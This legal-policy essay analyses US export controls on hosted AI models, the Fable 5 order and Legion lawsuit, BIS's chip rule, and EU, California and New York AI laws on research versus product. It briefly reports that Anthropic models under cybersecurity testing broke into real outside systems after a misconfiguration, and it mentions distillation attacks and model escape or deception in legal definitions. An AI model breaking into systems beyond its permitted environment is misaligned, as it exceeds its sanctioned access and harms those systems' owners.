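BIS's guidance to cloud companies is the main obstacle to applying export controls to users abroad. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR. It has also said that letting foreigners run commercial software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes these opinions. A Fable customer in Paris sends a question and gets back an answer, which resembles running software on somebody else's computer.

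For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to show a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so a brief look at an item may not count, and a theoretical chance of access does not. A person typing questions into Fable does not see its weights, design, or source code.

The Harvard Law Review essay strengthens this argument by comparing the model with compiled software. The deemed export rule covers source code but not compiled programs, which export law calls object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not legally count as releasing its source code. The essay argues that the possibility of reconstructing a model from its answers should likewise not be enough to count as a release of the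 model.

The comparison helps only with people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic would do better to argue that it sends no software at all. The comparison could also extend to the weights themselves, though the essay doesn't take it that far. People can't learn how a model works by reading its weights, and a computer processes weights much as it runs object code, so weights arguably belong with compiled programs. On that view, even giving Anthropic's foreign engineers the weights would not be a deemed export. But BIS listed weights as technology in 2025, and the essay treats direct access to them as probably a release.

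Anthropic could also have argued that the models were published, because anyone could use Fable. The essay considers this defence plausible, but it looks weaker than the others. Anthropic's customers could not obtain Fable's weights, let alone pass them on. In the diffusion rule, BIS used "published" for models whose weights anyone could download and contrasted them with closed models that people reached through an API. By that usage, Fable was closed even though it was open to public use.

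### The best case for the order

Commerce's strongest reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to acquire part of what Fable's weights contain without seeing them. One answer from Fable reveals very little about the model, but millions of carefully chosen answers can teach another model to behave much like it. Anthropic itself had often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were extracting its models' abilities this way. Commerce could therefore say that the danger was already real, unlike the theoretical access that BIS had dismissed in 2016.

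The diffusion rule gives this argument some support, because in it BIS accepted that a model trained on another model's answers inherits something worth counting. But BIS addressed this by counting computing operations and left API access uncontrolled, so it evidently did not think that every answer exported a piece of the model.

Distillation also takes a very large number of requests, usually from a few organisations. Preventing it could justify limiting bulk use or banning accounts linked to particular laboratories, but it does not explain why a tourist in New York could not use Fable for something as ordinary as a recipe.

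A second argument comes from sanctions law, where the Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services for Russia, so the government is used to treating remote services as something it can cut off. But Treasury acts under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers a wide range of transactions and bars controls on "informational materials". The export statute has no such bar. If Commerce borrowed Treasury's broad idea of a service, it would be using a power that Congress had given to another agency, without the protection for information that limits that agency.

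The answers theory is probably Commerce's better legal argument, because nobody disputes that a user receives an answer. But to justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about that. A narrower order could have required a licence only for specified kinds of cyber assistance.

Hoefer sees two theories of control underlying the dispute. Under the first, the government should restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something other models do not. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restriction, whatever other models can do. The diffusion rule largely followed the first theory by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. Anthropic relied on the same theory when it pointed to GPT-5.5. The second theory is easier to administer, and there is a real argument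 for it, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But it would also have given officials reason to restrict GPT-5.5, and they reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government laboratory, already tests advanced models, including with their safeguards removed. Hoefer objects that no published standard connects the center's findings to particular restrictions, so developers cannot tell what result would bring a letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block models found unacceptably risky in outside testing, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

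### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company also claimed that the model counted as protected informational material.

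*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, number 1:26-cv-02225, was a week old when Commerce lifted the order, and by early December there had been no reported ruling or dismissal. Since customers have Fable back, the government can argue that nothing remains for a judge to decide. Bernstein lost his chance of a final ruling after officials changed the rules, and Fouchier lost his after they granted the licence. Legion's best answer would be that Commerce can send another letter at any time.

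A judge who reached the merits would probably start with the meaning of "export" and might never get to the First Amendment. The courts that protected source code were ruling on something a person had written for others to read, while Legion's complaint is about losing access to a service.

### Chips behind the cloud

BIS addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time by regulating hardware. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule that took effect on 19 November. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, but the rule mainly concerns chips and servers. BIS was responding to Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips but could rent time on them in other countries.

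The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing capacity. That equals about 2,500 chips at BIS's main limit of 4,800 units each.

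The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. Moving chips already abroad from permitted customers to Chinese ones can also require a licence. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

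The same rule removed 4E091, so the control list no longer names model weights. The table shows how the three measures treat four uses of a powerful closed model. The June column applies only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the last column omits sanctions and controls on particular users.

| What the developer does | January 2025 rule, as written | Order of 12 June 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
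| Posts the weights online for anyone | Free | Licence | Free |
| Sends the weights to a German company | Free if the company meets security conditions | Licence | No entry for weights |
| Lets a German employee in California work with the weights | Free | Licence | No entry for weights |
| Lets a customer in Germany use the model online | Free | Licence | No restriction on the model's use |

The November rule leaves BIS's old opinion on cloud services partly intact. BIS made the export of the chips, over which its authority is undisputed, conditional on who would use them remotely. It did not declare that renting computing power is itself an export. Lawyers at Wiley Rein conclude that the rule greatly narrows the earlier freedom without abolishing it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims about the legality of some past data centre arrangements for Chinese companies, which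 could lead to separate disputes.

The rule raises doubt about whether remote use of an AI model is already an export. If it were, BIS would hardly have needed to regulate it through the chips, and an opponent of another order like the one in June could make that argument in court. The House had also passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use. Commerce could reply that the government sometimes clarifies a power it already has.

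The rule also shows that BIS can regulate remote use without checking every user's nationality. It applies only to large customers headquartered in listed countries, whereas the June order applied to every foreigner who used a model. An order aimed at distillation could similarly have required a licence only for companies from those countries that sent a model more than a set number of requests.

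## Where AI laws put the line between research and product

The chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 covers data centres with certain foreign customers but not a developer's domestic work. Laws written specifically for AI do cover domestic work, and most of them treat a model as research while its developer is still building it and as a product once outsiders can use it.

### Europe's line at the market

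The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has two main exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that people develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If astronomers build a model to sort images of galaxies and use it for nothing else, the Act does not cover the model or its output. The Act still covers a general chatbot when a chemist uses it for an experiment, because the developer did not build it only for science.

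Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development, including commercial work, on any system or model that has not yet reached the market or gone into service. A company can spend two years developing a product under this exemption, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation.

Neither exemption depends on an intention to publish. Article 2(6) depends on purpose, like the exemption in the EU's dual-use list, but it is more generous because it doesn't exclude research with practical aims. Ron Fouchier lost in Haarlem because the court found his goal practical, which would not have mattered under the AI Act's wording.

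The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Supplying a model free of charge can count as putting it on the market if the supply is part of a commercial activity, so a company that posts its model's weights online has probably released a product, while a doctoral student who posts them outside any commercial activity may not have.

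Developers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has "systemic risk", meaning abilities or reach that could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

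Above the same threshold, the line at the market also becomes less clear. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may happen during training. The risks it must assess include those from development. The Act's preamble says that a company's purely internal use of its own model generally creates no duties, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to them. The Act's definition, however, excludes models used for development before release. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the Act applies to a very strong model that a company trains, uses only in its own laboratory and never sells.

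The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (summarised in Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months and added two prohibited practices, but it did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the other main changes, which concern personal data used to detect bias and the enforcement powers of the Commission's AI Office. None of these changes concerns the exemptions for research or open-source models.

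### California and New York reach inside the company

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold, and the count includes computing for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties.

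*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deploying it, so a company can send an unreleased model to testers without publishing the report.

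Other duties begin before release. A large developer must publish a framework on how it manages catastrophic risk, including when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

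The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed the assessments of internal use from public disclosure and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, if spies copy the weights of an unreleased model, the developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

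New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and most of its definitions, including the weak clause on theft, but is stricter on procedure. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and need the state's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. A large developer also may not develop a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, a requirement close to registration.

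An early version of the RAISE Act also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The federal export entry for model weights, which BIS has since withdrawn, was meant to count the computing behind distillation.

Only New York exempts universities. Its law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. The exemption depends on the institution, as the ITAR exclusion does. It does not limit the size of the model or require the university to publish its results.

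California has no equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, and its revenue threshold is a poor substitute because a large research university can take in far more than $500 million a year. If such a university trained a model above the computing threshold, it would apparently have the same duties as a company. Few universities could pay for that much computing today, so the difference matters mainly for large consortia and for later years, when the same computing will cost less.

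### The bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. For a laboratory, the bills differ mainly in when the government could step in.

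The main control in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be a requirement that developers get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent organisations would do the testing.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish risk frameworks covering decisions about both internal and external deployment, according to a summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July set duties by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

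That draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the suspension made it harmful overall. Trahan's revised bill drops the suspension, but it has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

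The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go furthest in regulating research inside AI companies. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

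The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply before a system is tested or released. According to a November article in *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Because the bill would ban building these systems, it would cover them whether or not the work counts as research.

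Hashim and colleagues compare three regulatory bills and mention no exemption for universities or published work in any of them. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still asking for comments on their text in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, so universities that want an exemption still have time to ask for one.

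### Harm before release

Drawing the legal line at release suits products that do little until they are sold, such as a new drug, which harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse. But a frontier model can act while its developer is still testing it, because the tests consist of giving it tools and tasks.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Jacobs used incidents of this kind to argue for her bill. As Anthropic describes them, none of the four seems to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires injury, catastrophic damage or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

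Weights can also be stolen before release. They exist as a file throughout training, and a thief who copies them needs nothing more from the developer. A law that applies only from release does not cover how well the company guarded the file before then. California and New York partly fill this gap by making large developers publish their security practices for unreleased weights, though the companies write those practices themselves.

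The hardest case is a model that its developer never means to sell. A company may get more value from a strong model by using it to write code and run experiments for the next one than by selling it. Each model could help build its successor, and outsiders would learn about the series only when the company released something. If companies had to report only at release, the government would find out only after several steps it might have wanted to see. The SAFE AI Act's test before internal deployment is therefore a larger change than its test before release.

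American biology policy similarly screens grant applications. A biologist applies for a grant at a definite moment, but a model's abilities develop gradually, and its developers start using it for small jobs long before anyone decides that it is finished. California's law describes this moment as when a company uses a model "extensively internally", but does not define the phrase.

There is a good case for keeping the line at release anyway. Outsiders can see a release, and a model can harm most people only once many others have access to it. To enforce a rule on internal use, the state must either put inspectors in the laboratory or trust the company's own account. Without a size threshold, such a rule would also cover every graduate student who runs an experiment. Existing laws avoid this by limiting internal duties to a few very large developers, which seems sensible as long as only those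 developers can build dangerous models.

### When the product does the research

The line is also blurring because companies now sell models that make discoveries. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack in July 2026 that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength, for example, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack while working with one researcher. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, which would be a large expense for a graduate student but not for an intelligence agency.

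The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so publishing its weakness protected future users and endangered no current ones. The NSA's director worried in 1979 that academics would publish weaknesses in ciphers, but in this case it was good that they did. Whether to publish would be a harder question if banks already used the scheme, because an attacker might act faster than the banks could replace it.

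Existing rules treat the attack on HAWK separately from the model used to find it. The attack is published research, which American export law does not restrict. The AI Act does not count the model as research, because its developer did not build it solely for science. But a government that restricted the model because it could break ciphers would also have stopped the research that found the flaw. Under the 1990s encryption rules, officials could restrict a program and leave mathematicians free to work, but they cannot do that when the program itself does some of the mathematics.

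California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover such work. It includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Like the EU's public domain exemption, this exception does not cover new discoveries.

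Neither of the two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, regulates what a company does with a discovery like this. Anthropic chose to publish, but a company that kept such an attack to itself or sold it would not have broken either law by doing so.

### Four objects and six views

Suppose a company finds a way to train a strong general model with a tenth of the usual computing. It writes a paper about the method, shares the training code, saves the model's weights and lets customers use the model online. The table shows how each of the six views, applied on its own, would treat the paper, the code, the weights and the online service. "Licence" means that the view would let a government require one.

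| View | Paper on the method | Training code | Model weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free if meant for publication | Free | Free if the company will post it | Free if anyone may download them | Licence, because customers never receive the model |
| Free until it has a practical aim | Licence, unless the main aim was to understand how models learn | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Depends on possible harm | Licence only if the saving would let many more people build a dangerous model | As for the paper, but more likely | Depends on what the model can do | Depends on what it can do with its filters on |
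| Ideas free, tools licensed | Free | Disputed, as with encryption code | Licence | Licence |
| No licence to publish | Free | Free if people use it to explain the method | Unsettled | Licence possible, since selling a service is not the same as publishing |
| Depends on the recipient | Free once published | Free once posted, otherwise depends on who gets it | Depends on who gets them, which the company can't control once it posts them | Depends on the customer |

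The paper is the easiest object to classify and may have the largest effect on the others. If the method works, a model that used to need 10²⁶ operations to train can be matched by one trained with 10²⁵. The new model is well below the thresholds in California and New York, and the European presumption, which applies only above 10²⁵, doesn't cover it. Publishing an article that no AI statute regulates could therefore take a whole class of models out of those statutes. California has allowed for something like this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make.

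Training code, like encryption source code, is partly an explanation and partly a working tool. But anyone who downloads an encryption program can run it immediately, whereas training code for a frontier model is of little use without thousands of chips and a great deal of data. Controlling training code would mostly affect scientists who want to check the method.

The views differ most on model weights. Posting them is the most open thing a developer can do, but it also gives everyone a working tool that nobody can take back. Under Judge Krause's test in the Defense Distributed case, weights would be hard to defend as speech, because hardly anyone reads them to learn anything.

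Hosted access is the only one of the four that the developer can withdraw. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order in June. A company can also keep records, filter answers, limit bulk requests and close accounts. The recipient-based view, which makes little sense for a file that anybody may copy, works reasonably well for hosted access because the company can check each account.

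### Proposals for a research exemption

There are strong arguments for exempting published work, which would carry the EAR's present test into AI law. Restricting material that everyone already has protects nobody. Researchers could tell before starting whether the exemption covered them, and outsiders could study open models for flaws that the developer had missed. The government would also avoid having to license publication, a practice courts have often distrusted.

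The strongest argument against exempting all published AI work, including weights, comes from the rules on files for 3D-printed guns. The US Bureau of Industry and Security controls files that are ready to load into a machine even after someone has posted them online, and weights are just as ready to use. The argument is weak for papers, since a reader still has to do the work, and for training code. The EU AI Act already distinguishes among open models, giving them lighter duties until they reach systemic risk. Exempting papers and code, and deciding separately about the strongest weights, would give proponents most of what they want.

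Other proposals would exempt only universities that stay below a computing threshold. New York's exemption is broader because it has no threshold. Its defenders can say that campuses train nothing close to the largest commercial models, and that students learn by building models. Compliance staff are also expensive, and the Carnegie Mellon study of pathogen research suggested that security rules can reduce laboratories' output. A threshold would let a professor know in advance that a project was exempt.

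The recreation of horsepox is an awkward precedent because its risk came from the choice of virus, not the size of the project. Small AI projects can raise the same problem, as when researchers restored some of a biology model's dangerous abilities by training it on data its developers had left out. A company could also avoid reporting requirements by moving work to a university campus.

Legislators could reduce both risks with narrower wording. New York's exemption removes every duty, so a university whose model caused a serious incident would not have to report it under the RAISE Act. A better version would exempt universities from the frameworks and quarterly summaries but still require them to report incidents. It could also exclude projects whose sponsor can block publication, as the EAR does, so that a company could not use the exemption for secret work.

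Under staged access, a developer first gives a model to vetted organisations, aiming to get the benefits of research without a general release. Defenders of computer systems could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. Both state laws already allow for this, since giving outsiders a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations showed that a company can run such a programme.

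The NSABB's plan to share the methods in the H5N1 papers selectively failed because nobody had a way to do it. Hosted access solves the technical part of that problem, because the developer can let a scientist use a model without handing it over. Somebody still has to decide who gets access. Commerce did so for Mythos 5, but a virologist in Rotterdam or a security researcher in Nairobi might have as good a reason for access as the companies on its list, and no one to ask. Staged release works badly for weights, since one careless recipient can release them to everybody.

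Controls based on measured capability target the danger directly. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable each time somebody finds a way to train with less of it. Under a capability test, a small model that designs pathogens could be controlled and a very large one that only predicts the weather could be exempt. Testing could also take place before internal use, as under the SAFE AI Act, when a rule triggered by release would not yet apply.

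But testers have to agree on what a result means. The NSABB's members could not agree about Fouchier's paper, and Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one tester's findings were. A test also measures only what testers thought to try. In two years, HAWK's expert reviewers missed what a model and one researcher found in 60 hours, so a panel of experts may not know which abilities to look for.

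Developers can calculate for themselves whether a model exceeds a computing threshold. Lawmakers could use such thresholds to decide which models must be tested, then use the test results to decide which restrictions apply. This would work only if the government published in advance which results lead to which restrictions, and gave developers a quick way to challenge a finding. It would also need a separate route to testing for small specialised models, because they would never reach the threshold.
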